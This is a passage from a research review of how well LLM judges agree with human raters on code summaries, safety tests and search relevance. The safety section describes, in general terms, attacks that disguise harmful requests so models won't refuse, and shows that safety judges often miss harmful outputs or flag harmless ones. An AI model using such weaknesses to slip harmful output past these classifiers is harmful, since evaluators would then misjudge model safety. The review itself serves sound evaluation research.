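For a cleaner control, the researchers split the six raters into two groups of three. One group identified the contested commit messages, and the other supplied both the human baseline and the pooled label. GPT-4's lead on contested "why" ratings averaged 0.03 over all 20 ways of choosing the first group. In another version, five raters chose the messages and supplied the label against which both GPT-4 and the sixth rater were scored. The sixth rater led by 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.12. GPT-4 kept a small, significant lead of 0.07 when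 compared with individual raters, but in that comparison the same six people had chosen the messages and set the baseline.

Selecting only the items on which everyone agreed favors the human raters, because their alpha is then 1.00 by definition and no judge can be expected to match it. A fairer test is to select the commit messages on which five raters were unanimous and score the sixth rater on them. The sixth scored 0.93 on "what" and 0.76 on "why", and GPT-4 was still significantly lower on both. On readability, the same correction cut Mistral Large's deficit on the clearest snippets from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant. Claude 3 Sonnet's deficit on the unanimous sentence pairs would probably shrink too.

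### Human-Ceiling Agreement

Many judges are hard to rank when results are split by criterion and level of disagreement, so He and colleagues propose a single score, Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA). It places a judge on a scale where 0 means scoring at random and 1 means agreeing with people as much as they agree with one another. HCA doesn't need a pooled label or a cut-off for contested items.

For each item $i$, let $H_i$ be the average distance between two people's scores, $J_i$ the average distance between the judge's score and a person's, and $R_i$ the distance expected from a random scorer. The random scorer ignores the item and draws each score as often as people used it across the benchmark. Then

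$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - J_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is large when people agree with one another much more closely than a random scorer would agree with them, and zero when they agree no more closely than that.

He and colleagues work through an example with three items, three raters and a scale from 1 to 5 on which every score is equally common. If all three people give a 5, the random scorer is 4, 3, 2, 1 or 0 points away, or 2 on average. The people are 0 points apart, so the weight is 2. The judge gives a 4 to each of the first two items:

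| People's scores | $H_i$ | $R_i$ | Weight | $J_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 8/3 | 26/15 | 0 | no effect |

On the third item, people are further from each other than a random scorer would be from them, so it drops out. On the other two, the judge improves on random scoring by 1 point each, while people improve on it by 2 points and by 2/3 of a point. With the weights, this gives

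$$\frac{2 \times 1 + \frac{2}{3} \times 1}{2 \times 2 + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{2}{3}} = \frac{2.67}{4.44} = 0.60$$

The judge covers 60% of the weighted distance between random scoring and human agreement.

On the second item, the judge is closer to the people (1/3) than they are to each other (2/3), only because it gave the most common score. A judge that reliably gives the most common score can get an HCA above 1. He et al. warn that such a result shows closeness to the panel, not necessarily better judgement.

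The weights also favor the human raters. They are largest where these raters agreed, and some of that agreement is luck. A new rater from the same population wouldn't benefit from that chance agreement and would probably score somewhat below 1, so an HCA slightly under 1 is weak evidence that a judge is worse than a person.

In the real data, contested messages make up half of the "why" ratings but only 17% of the weight. GPT-4 had an HCA of 0.87 on "why", and GPT-4-turbo had an HCA of 0.57 on the content adequacy of Java summaries.

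Elangovan and colleagues had proposed another way to avoid relying on a single correct rating, by comparing the distribution of the judge's scores with that of human scores. In their plot of coherence scores for news summaries, Mistral Large almost never gave a 5, although the median human score was 5 for over 24% of the summaries. Such comparisons reveal these patterns well, but they can miss large errors on a few items because they group many items together.

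### Newer judges

The judges in the original studies were old by the time of the reanalysis, so He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. They added two multi-agent methods. In CodeVisionary, model agents score an item separately and then negotiate a shared score. SE-Jury combines the results of several judging strategies. They ran both on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because these methods need many calls per item and a larger model would have cost too much.

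These are the alphas with the pooled label for some of the criteria:

| | Java content adequacy | Java conciseness | Commit "what" | Commit "why" | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out person | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| Original judge | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.19 |
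| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | −0.01 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| SE-Jury | 0.54 | −0.19 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.46 |

The three newer models were not consistently better than GPT-4. All three did better on "what" and worse on "why". Of the nine criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-4 on four, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each beat it on two. All three did significantly worse than the held-out person on every criterion.

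The comparison with the original judges isn't entirely fair to the newer models, though. Zeng et al. tried 32 combinations of model, prompt and scoring format on the same 400 messages and chose the best one for GPT-4. He et al. reused that prompt word for word. GPT-4's 0.75 on "why" therefore benefits from tuning to these labels, and the newer models might do better with prompts chosen for them.

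The conciseness scores probably reflect strictness more than skill. People gave most of the Java summaries a 5 or close to it, so a judge that regularly gives a 3 or 4 can have an alpha near zero. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly had an alpha of −0.03 on the 85 commit messages whose "why" scores were unanimous. He and colleagues attribute such low figures to skewed scores, which have little of the variation that alpha depends on. On HCA, which handles skewed scores better, Opus scored 0.76 for "why" overall and GPT-4 still led with 0.87.

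The clearest exceptions are the two multi-agent methods on readability, which scored 0.52 and 0.46 against the held-out student's 0.40, though neither lead is significant. When He and colleagues scored CodeVisionary and the held-out student against the same eight students, CodeVisionary's lead grew to 0.16 and became significant. CodeVisionary may therefore be better than one student at predicting the other students' ratings.

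That standard is easy to meet when the students agree so little. The benefit may not come from having several agents either. GPT-5.4-mini alone had an HCA of 0.99 on readability, compared with 1.13 for CodeVisionary and 1.09 for SE-Jury, and their confidence intervals overlap. Even random scoring comes close to human agreement on this benchmark, which leaves little room to rank judges.

SE-Jury's poor results elsewhere don't contradict the original claim for it, because its developers designed it to assess correctness and left other qualities for later. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025), which introduced it as SWE-Judge, reported that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other when judging generated code and repairs. Those results don't carry over to conciseness, for which its scores were worse than random.

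### Panels of three

The held-out baseline works poorly with three raters because it leaves only two people to compare the third with. In the earlier example, where everyone gives the usual verdict 80% of the time, a judge agrees with the majority of three people on 74% of answers. A held-out person is compared with only two others, who have no majority when they disagree. If such a tie earns half a mark, the person scores 68%, the same as the agreement between two individuals, so holding the person out gains nothing. An equally good judge still appears six points better.

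He and colleagues say that the baseline needs at least four raters to reduce the noise effectively, and their cleaner control for selection needs six. The code summaries had only three. This shortfall doesn't undermine the finding that GPT-4-turbo was worse than people on the summaries, because the remaining bias favours the judge. But that bias weakens the claim that CodeVisionary matched people on conciseness, where it scored 0.53 against 0.56 for people in Java and 0.55 against 0.54 in Python. A fairer test would compare both CodeVisionary and the held-out person with the same two raters.

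Small panels also make the baseline depend on how it is calculated. On the summaries, averaging the three held-out results instead of combining them into one alpha changed the gaps by up to 0.11 and reversed the sign of one that was close to zero. The same change moved the gaps by at most 0.05 on the two larger panels. The released summary ratings don't identify the raters, so each "held-out person" is a column of scores from several people, and nobody can check whether one harsh rater accounts for much of the disagreement.

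He and colleagues recommend that people keep reviewing contested items. But a company only learns which items are contested by having several people rate them, which is the expense it wanted to avoid by using the judge. Running the judge repeatedly is unlikely to identify them. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 20 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet for each pair of sentences. The model's agreement with itself was 0.97 on the pairs where all five people agreed and 0.93 on the most disputed pairs, where people's agreement with each other was 0.04.

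## Safety testing: what the human labels leave out

Before a developer releases a language model, safety testers try to make it produce harmful output, such as help with a crime. They use attacks, which are ways of disguising or altering a request so that the model won't refuse it. An LLM judge then labels each output harmful or harmless. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the judge found at least one harmful output.

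The judge can call a harmless output harmful (a false alarm), which makes the model look more dangerous than it is, or call a harmful output harmless (a miss), which makes the model look safer than it is. In the software engineering studies, people rated every item in the comparison. Safety testers can have millions of outputs, mostly refusals, so they have to choose which ones people will read. That choice can determine which kind of mistake a study can find.

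### When the outputs change

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that the usual validation of safety judges doesn't match how researchers use them. Developers check a judge against human labels on a fixed set of outputs and report high agreement. Other researchers then run it on outputs that may differ from that set in three ways. Attacks can leave a model's text distorted or partly garbled. Models also refuse and answer in different styles. Finally, some topics are harder to judge than others, since propaganda can be subtle while explicit violence is usually obvious.

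To test this, the researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. They sent these to four open models, either directly or through one of four attacks. People rated the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The ratings measured willingness to comply, not accuracy, so a dangerous recipe that wouldn't work still counted as harmful.

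The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves. Hired raters labelled another 4,272 after passing a ten-example quiz. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired raters' assignments and agreed with 95% of their harmful-or-harmless verdicts. If those 90 had the same mix of verdicts as the whole set, chance would produce about 66% agreement, so 95% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.85. The labels seem fairly consistent, although 90 is a small check on 4,272.

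The study compared four judges against these labels: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and HarmBench's own classifier. The researchers selected 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% according to the paper's text, but 53% according to a figure caption. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model.

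Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless wouldn't have helped much. The researchers calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful output higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. On Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On outputs that the other three judges all misjudged, a judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%. For some requests, the judges repeatedly agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

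The researchers suggest testing models only on requests where judges are accurate. On the 41 easiest of the 100 requests, the judges' average accuracy rose to 70%. The researchers chose those 41 by the judges' accuracy on the same labels, so part of the rise is probably due to chance and wouldn't recur with new outputs. A benchmark built this way would also leave out the kinds of harm that judges are worst at recognising.

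Other studies support the view that a judge's accuracy depends on the outputs it is judging. *MultiBreak* (2026) compared GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts with people's on outputs from five models and found especially low agreement for two, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. For these models, two newer judges gave attack success rates about 30 points apart. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), changing the style of the outputs increased by up to 0.24 the share of harmful outputs that a judge missed.

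### People saw only what a screen had flagged

The near-chance accuracy in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also depends on how the researchers chose outputs for people to label. They first ran a fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, on every output, and people then labelled only the ones it flagged as harmful. Labelling every output would have used up the budget on thousands of refusals, because one attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them fail.

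People labelled 6,642 flagged outputs and found 1,437 of them (22%) harmful, so the screen was wrong about the other 78%. The paper swaps the two percentages, reporting 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless.

This sample can't contain any harmful outputs that the screen missed, because nobody read the outputs it passed. It includes the other four judges' misses only when the screen caught those outputs. If all five judges fail to recognise some indirect way of giving harmful advice, nobody read outputs of that kind.

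Medical researchers call this partial verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely than others to get the definitive one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, gives an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Had cancer on biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
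| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, and 5 of them had cancer. At that rate, about 50 of the 400 had cancer. By the same reasoning, so did about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans. The scan therefore found about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. If doctors had done biopsies only after abnormal scans, as the safety researchers in effect did, the scan would have appeared to find every cancer.

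The screen also made the task harder for the four judges, for two reasons. First, it removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. Suppose a judge is right about 57% of flagged outputs and 99% of the rest, and the screen flags one output in ten. Its accuracy over all outputs is 0.1 × 57% + 0.9 × 99%, or about 95%, so the same judge could correctly be reported as 95% or 57% accurate, depending on whether the unflagged outputs are counted. Second, one judge had already mistaken the remaining harmless outputs for harmful ones, so other judges were more likely than usual to do the same.

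People's harmfulness ratings didn't rise as the attacks ran longer, which could mean the extra computation achieved nothing. But the researchers say in an appendix that the screen probably increased the share of non-refusals, which would explain why the ratings were already fairly high at the start.

The "coin flip" figure therefore estimates how well these judges sort outputs that another judge has flagged. This matters for attack success rates because false alarms among flagged outputs inflate them. The judges might still do better than chance on everything a model writes.

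The four judges also date from 2024, but their age can't be the whole explanation. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested the same HarmBench classifier on 400 responses, each labeled by three people, and the classifier agreed with the majority 88.3% of the time. Some of those responses were refusals. Mu's second set had no refusals, and 73 of its 330 responses (22%) were harmful, the same share as in the flagged outputs. On that set, the two best methods, both using a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 model, agreed with people 95.2% and 93.0% of the time, compared with 78% for calling every response harmless.

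So neither the HarmBench classifier's age nor the absence of refusals is enough to make a judge do no better than chance. The more likely causes are the distorted outputs and the screen's selection of harmless outputs that look harmful. But Mu's sets may be unusually easy, because one model wrote all the responses in the second set and each set came from a team that was also proposing an evaluator.

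### Correcting a success rate

Researchers can correct for a judge's false alarms by multiplying the attack success rate it reports by its precision, the share of its flags that are right. If a judge flags an attack as successful on 80% of requests, but only a quarter of those flags are right, the corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* applied this correction to the results for one model, and the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest corrected rate.

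That attack makes many attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000. After 1,000 harmless outputs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. After 10,000, it is over 99.9%. If a single flag counts as a success, an attack that makes enough attempts can appear to succeed on almost every request without producing anything harmful.

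The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. At 22% precision, each flag has a 22% chance of being right. If ten flags were independent, the chance that at least one was right would be 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92%. The real figure is probably lower, because the judge can wrongly flag all ten outputs for the same reason.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't add the misses back. The share of outputs that are really harmful is

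$$h = f \times p + (1 - f) \times m$$

where $f$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags, $p$ is its precision, and $m$ is the share of the passed outputs that are harmful. The correction keeps the first part and treats the second as zero. This is reasonable if nearly all the passed outputs are refusals, but a study that labels only flagged outputs has no data on $m$.

### Labelling both sides of the verdict

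Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, did collect that data. They were testing a new way to train models to refuse harmful requests, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. To check it, they drew 100 responses that it had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. Two of the authors labelled all 200 without seeing the judge's verdict, the model or the training method, then settled their disagreements:

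| | People: unsafe | People: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 99 | 1 |
| Judge: safe | 13 | 87 |

The judge agreed with people on 186 of the 200 responses, or 93%. If people had labelled only the responses the judge called unsafe, they would have found one of its errors and missed the other 13. The judge's measured precision would have been 99%, and using that figure to correct the harmful rate would have slightly lowered a rate that was already too low.

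Because the authors fixed the sample at half unsafe and half safe, its totals don't describe the judge's work in the main experiment. In the sample, the judge caught 99 of 112 unsafe responses, or 88%. But after standard training, it called only 23.5% of responses harmful, so each error among the passed responses stands for more responses than an error among the flagged ones. Reweighting means multiplying the error rate on each side by that side's real share. If 13% of passed responses are harmful whichever training method produced them, the results are:

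| | Standard training | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's harmful rate | 23.5% | 9.9% |
| Corrected for false alarms only | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| Corrected for false alarms and misses | 33.2% | 21.5% |
| Share of harmful responses that the judge catches | 70% | 46% |

On these figures, the new method removes about 35% of harmful responses instead of 58%, and the absolute improvement falls from 13.6 points to 11.7.

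Kumar and colleagues conclude the opposite, that the judge's misses make their reported improvement conservative, because standard training leaves more harmful responses for the judge to miss. That follows if the judge misses a fixed share of harmful responses. The table is instead based on the assumption that a fixed share of passed responses is harmful, and the new method has more passed responses. We can't tell which assumption is more accurate because the published counts combine both training methods with untrained models, for which the judge called about 85% of responses harmful. Many of the 13 misses may have come from the untrained models. A breakdown of the misses by training method would help.

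Even then, 13 is a small number. The 95% confidence interval for 13 in 100 is about 8% to 21%, which would put the harmful rate after standard training between 29% and 39%. The full title of the simulation study with the biopsy example states that statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few misses.

Other judges err in the opposite direction. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a person checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts on 855 responses from AI agents with a memory of earlier tasks. The judge caught 175 of 177 unsafe responses but also flagged 112 of 678 safe ones. Labelling only the flagged responses would have revealed 112 of its 114 errors. But researchers can't know which way a judge tends to err until people have labelled both the responses it flagged and the ones it passed.

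A judge can even miss every harmful output and still agree fairly often with the reference. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight models sort the same 900 responses into four categories, including refusing, evading and complying. Llama-3.1-8B never chose "complying". It still agreed with the reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78% of responses, because most were clear refusals. Counting how often a judge uses each label would reveal this problem without human labels.

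But label counts can't show whether the reference judge is right. To check this, Bin Safi had people label samples from two sets of 900 responses and reweighted the results to the full sets. By the human labels, 27.1% and 28.2% of responses complied, compared with 16.5% and 14.9% by Gemini's labels on the same items. Reweighting made these estimates less certain because a few labels represented a large part of each set. The 99 and 89 responses that people rated gave estimates only as precise as those from simple random samples of 59 and 33.

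Newer judges can still miss the same outputs as older ones. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), people found ten harmful responses among those that an automated safety judge had confidently passed. GPT-4o-mini caught none of the ten, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught the same one. This is a severe test, since it includes only harmful responses that the safety judge had missed. Among responses the safety judge was unsure about, GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight of the nine harmful ones and wrongly flagged 26% of the harmless ones, while GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 58%.

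### Current judges on a broader sample

The strongest evidence for current judges comes from *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026), which tests whether models will help with research misconduct, such as inventing data. It has 270 scenarios, each written as five requests. Four ask for help with misconduct, some more openly than others, and the fifth is legitimate. Sixteen models produced 21,600 responses, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each one complied or refused.

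Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each version of the request, balanced across models and topics. Three responses were failed generations, which left 997. The sample didn't depend on the judges' verdicts. Models often complied and often refused, so the sample contained plenty of both and could reveal the judges' misses as well as their false alarms. Such a sample would work less well for rare harms, which it could easily leave out.

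GPT-5.5 had a kappa of 0.857 with the majority label of the three people, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 0.868. Pairs of people had kappas from 0.852 to 0.894. As in earlier cases, this comparison favours the judges, because they are compared with a majority while people are compared only with each other. But Meguimtsop and colleagues also compared the judges with each person separately. Those kappas ranged from 0.804 to 0.922, so the judges agreed with individual people about as much as people agreed with one another.

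The overall kappas are somewhat flattering to judges and people alike. Legitimate requests have their own pair of labels, which a judge can't confuse with the labels for misconduct. The kappa formula treats such mix-ups as possible, which lowers the agreement expected by chance to about 36%. For the four misconduct versions alone, the published figures imply a kappa of about 0.77 for GPT-5.5. Agreement also varied a lot between versions:

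| Version of the request | Kappa among the three people | GPT-5.5's kappa with the majority | GPT-5.5's percentage agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 0.618 | 0.616 | 87.5% |
| Overt | 0.898 | 0.858 | 93.0% |
| Covert | 0.657 | 0.545 | 77.7% |
| Most covert | 0.898 | 0.910 | 96.5% |
| Legitimate | 0.839 | 0.870 | 99.0% |

The low kappa for the most overt requests is partly due to skew, since models refused 79% of them. Skew can't explain the low kappa for the covert requests, which models refused 45% of the time. The more likely reason is that the most overt and the covert requests tend to ask for advice, such as whether a shortcut is acceptable or how to present an unfinished experiment. The other two misconduct versions ask for a finished product, such as a table row with invented results. Raters can easily see whether a response contains the invented row, but advice on presentation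 can be partly honest and partly misleading.

These judges read ordinary prose that models had written in reply to readable requests, so their success doesn't show that they can judge the distorted outputs that attacks produce. The same judge's results can also differ between tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people on only 82% of the 200 responses in the study by Kumar and colleagues, the lowest rate among four judges. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), which covers AI systems that act in the physical world, the same model had reference answers and specific criteria to work from, and it came close to the consensus of two experts on a sample of 400 responses.

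Automated judges can also fail to give a verdict. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no usable verdict on 979 of the 21,600 responses in *SciIntBench*, most often on the most covert requests, and its agreement figure excludes those cases. GPT-5.5 failed on only 108, which is why Meguimtsop and colleagues used it for their main results, including the 45% refusal rate on covert requests. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the majority of human raters on 44 of the 197 covert responses they checked. If most of those errors went in the same direction, the true refusal rate could be up to 22 points higher or lower.

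## Search engines: when the person who wrote the query is the best judge

In several of the cases so far, people who had helped create an evaluation also rated its outputs, which made their ratings a weaker check. In search evaluation, organisers often want this overlap, because whether a page is a good result depends on what the searcher wanted, and a stranger can only guess that. Someone who types "hubble telescope achievements" may want only scientific discoveries, or may be just as happy to read how astronauts repaired the telescope.

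### How TREC collects judgements

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has tested search systems every year since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes the traditional procedure. An assessor invents a topic, a written description of something to search for. Research teams run their systems on the topic, and each system returns a ranked list of documents. NIST merges the top of every list into a pool. The assessor who invented the topic then reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant. For a typical track (TREC's term for a contest), this takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

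These assessors are creator-raters, but they created only the topic. They have no search system of their own to favour.

In the Microsoft study *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) call the topic's author the single best judge of what the query means, and they count any other rater's disagreement with the author's label as an error. Hiring more raters doesn't help if none of them realises, for example, that a person who types a company's name often just wants its website.

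People who write queries can be inconsistent judges too. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment in which assessors who saw a document again gave it the same label only 52% of the time.

### Gold, silver and bronze judges

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, found that replacing the query's author with another judge mostly didn't spoil the evaluation. For topics from an early TREC, two more assessors judged documents that the main assessor had already judged. For any two assessors, the documents that both called relevant made up only 42% to 49% of those that at least one called relevant. But when Voorhees ranked the search systems by different sets of judgements, the rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, which means that about 97% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. NIST's slides on the work report similar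 results for other queries, measures and types of assessor.

One reason is that a strict assessor lowers every system's score, usually by similar amounts. Another is that disagreements about individual documents tend to cancel out over dozens of topics. Neither helps when the disagreements consistently favour one kind of system.

In *Relevance assessment*, Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008) compared three classes of judge on search within an organisation, where people look for documents they need for their work. Gold judges had written the topics and were experts in the task. Silver judges were experts but hadn't written the topics, and bronze judges were neither topic authors nor experts. Gold judges covered 33 topics and bronze judges 50.

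Agreement between the three groups was low. System scores and rankings differed slightly but consistently between them, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace experts. NIST's catalogue lists the same work under Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), *Relevance assessment*, with a milder abstract, which concludes that bronze judges may be able to replace experts, with some caution. In both versions, gold judges are preferable. A small shift in scores is consistent with either conclusion, because it matters only when the systems being compared have close scores.

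The results of Voorhees and Bailey and colleagues are therefore compatible for most purposes. They conflict when the replacement judges neither wrote the queries nor have expertise, and the goal is to tell which of two similar systems is better. Voorhees's extra assessors all worked for TREC, so that comparison was closer to gold against silver than to gold against bronze. If engineers are searching for technical data sheets and bronze judges mistake these for clutter, a system that is good at finding data sheets will lose points on topic after topic, so adding topics won't correct the error.

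*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on a 2019 TREC collection, with two new annotators for every topic. Agreement was again low, and the system rankings were again stable. The researchers also scored the new annotators as if they were search systems, and could no longer meaningfully distinguish the best systems from the annotators. They suggest a practical limit of about 0.81 on nDCG@10, which measures how well a system orders its first ten results and has a maximum of 1. A system that scores higher may have learned the habits of the original assessors. This is overfitting unless those assessors are the searchers, in which case learning their habits is partly the purpose of a search engine.

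### Testing a model against the searchers themselves

Thomas and colleagues tested GPT-4 against both kinds of author, the people who write topics for TREC and people using Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

For the TREC test, GPT-4 labelled 3,000 pairs of a topic and a document from a 2004 collection. Its Cohen's kappa with the people who wrote the topics ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 versions of the prompt. Rewording the best version in 42 ways gave kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason why some wordings did better. Earlier studies had found a kappa of 0.52 between two groups of trained assessors, and 0.24 to 0.52 for crowd workers. A well-chosen prompt therefore did at least as well as a person who hadn't written the topic, although the studies used different documents. Choosing the prompt by its results wasn't just fitting noise, because in 1,000 random splits of the data,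 the prompt that did best on one half always beat the plainest prompt on the other.

Two-thirds of the documents in the sample were relevant, but only 6% of those in the full set of judgements were. When GPT-4 called a document in the sample relevant, the person who wrote the query agreed 94% of the time. The published figures imply that GPT-4 also called about 10% of the non-relevant documents relevant. At that rate, only about a third of the documents it called relevant in the full set would really be relevant.

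Even so, GPT-4's labels put 110 sets of search results in roughly the same order as the query writers' labels did, with a tau of 0.77 to 0.86 depending on the measure. That means the two rankings disagreed on the order of 7% to 12% of the pairs, compared with about 3% when Voorhees changed the human judges.

For the Bing test, the reference labels came from people who had made the searches, mostly while doing their normal work or using the site as members of the public. They marked results as good, neutral or bad at or close to the time of the search. This gave about 2.5 million pairs of a better and a worse result, in about ten languages, and a labeller was accurate if it scored the better one higher. Thomas and colleagues compared four groups of labellers:

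| Labeller | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 |
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |

The employees were mainly scientists and engineers who worked on measuring search quality. Only the searchers' own labels could show that GPT-4 was right more often than the employees.

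The comparison favours GPT-4 in one way, because Microsoft chose its prompt to match labels of this kind. The table also gives no absolute accuracy, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4 got the searcher's preference wrong. But retraining part of Bing's ranking system on GPT-4's labels produced roughly six months' worth of improvement in one step.

The Bing data also gave GPT-4 a description of what each searcher needed. Ordinary queries come without one, and Thomas and colleagues expect labels for them to be less accurate. So the test mostly shows that GPT-4 can apply a stated intention well, and is weaker evidence of how well it can guess the intention from the query alone.

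### Can a model replace the assessors?

Microsoft's model and data were private, so Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) released UMBRELA, an open-source version of the method. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, used it with GPT-4o to score 77 runs (each one system's results for all the topics) in a 2024 TREC track. NIST assessors judged 27 topics entirely by hand for comparison. The rankings from the two sets of labels had a tau of 0.89, and the researchers concluded that UMBRELA could replace manual judgements when ranking systems. Having assessors correct the model's labels brought no obvious benefit. UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors, labelling about 110 passages per topic as containing at least part of an answer, compared with their 84.

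The topics came from Bing's search logs, and these assessors picked the ones that interested them, so they weren't gold judges as Bailey and colleagues use the term. Like GPT-4o, they had to work out what a stranger had meant by queries such as "why disability insurance is a smart investment".

Soboroff, who also co-authored the large-scale study, argues against letting a model write the labels. If a model were good at recognising relevant documents, a search engine could use it to choose the results, and the evaluation would then compare the model with itself. The labels also limit how high a newer system can score, because it loses points whenever it finds a relevant document that the older model had labelled irrelevant.

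Soboroff had seen something similar in a 2001 experiment that labelled random documents from the pool as relevant. The best systems looked like the worst, because both kinds find documents that few other systems find.

Soboroff accepts that human labels also set a ceiling on measurable performance, but he regards human performance as the goal. This defence is convincing when the assessor wrote the query, because their wishes define what the system should find, but weaker when they are interpreting someone else's query and may have misunderstood it. The ceiling also matters less when comparing systems that are well below it.

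Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, looked more closely at the tau of 0.89. Weak systems are easy to tell apart from good ones and raise the overall figure, so they recalculated it for the better systems alone. They also simulated what would happen if every system used UMBRELA's labels to reorder its own results before submitting them:

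| Systems, ranked by human labels | Tau for the original results | Tau after reordering with UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Researchers mostly want to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, and a tau of 0.51 means that UMBRELA and the assessors disagreed about the order of 24% of pairs among the top 20 systems. But two people would also disagree more about systems that perform similarly. Clarke and Dietz don't report how well a second set of human judgements would have matched the first on these 20 systems, and they acknowledge that results from 27 topics may be noisy. Their figures show that the choice between UMBRELA and the assessors affects how the top systems are ranked, but they don't show that UMBRELA is worse than another assessor would be.

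Their evidence on circularity is stronger. Clarke's team had entered a run that deliberately imitated the evaluation by using GPT-4o to grade and compare passages. It ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. In the simulation, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. Reordering also consistently improved the results by human standards, so UMBRELA is useful inside a search system and therefore unsafe as an independent check. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) had considered the reply that such a model might be too expensive to use for searching, but noted that this fails if the model only has to reorder a few documents.

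### TREC in 2025

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports newer results from a harder task, in which each topic is a request of several sentences. Writing these requests by hand was too laborious, so an automated process produced them by combining groups of related queries. As a result, the requests had no human author who could say what they meant. Assessors chose 22 of the 105 topics and graded documents from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request each one covered.

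The best automated labels matched the assessors' exact grades 34% of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. GPT-5 matched 29%. That kappa is low, even though matching exactly on a five-grade scale is hard.

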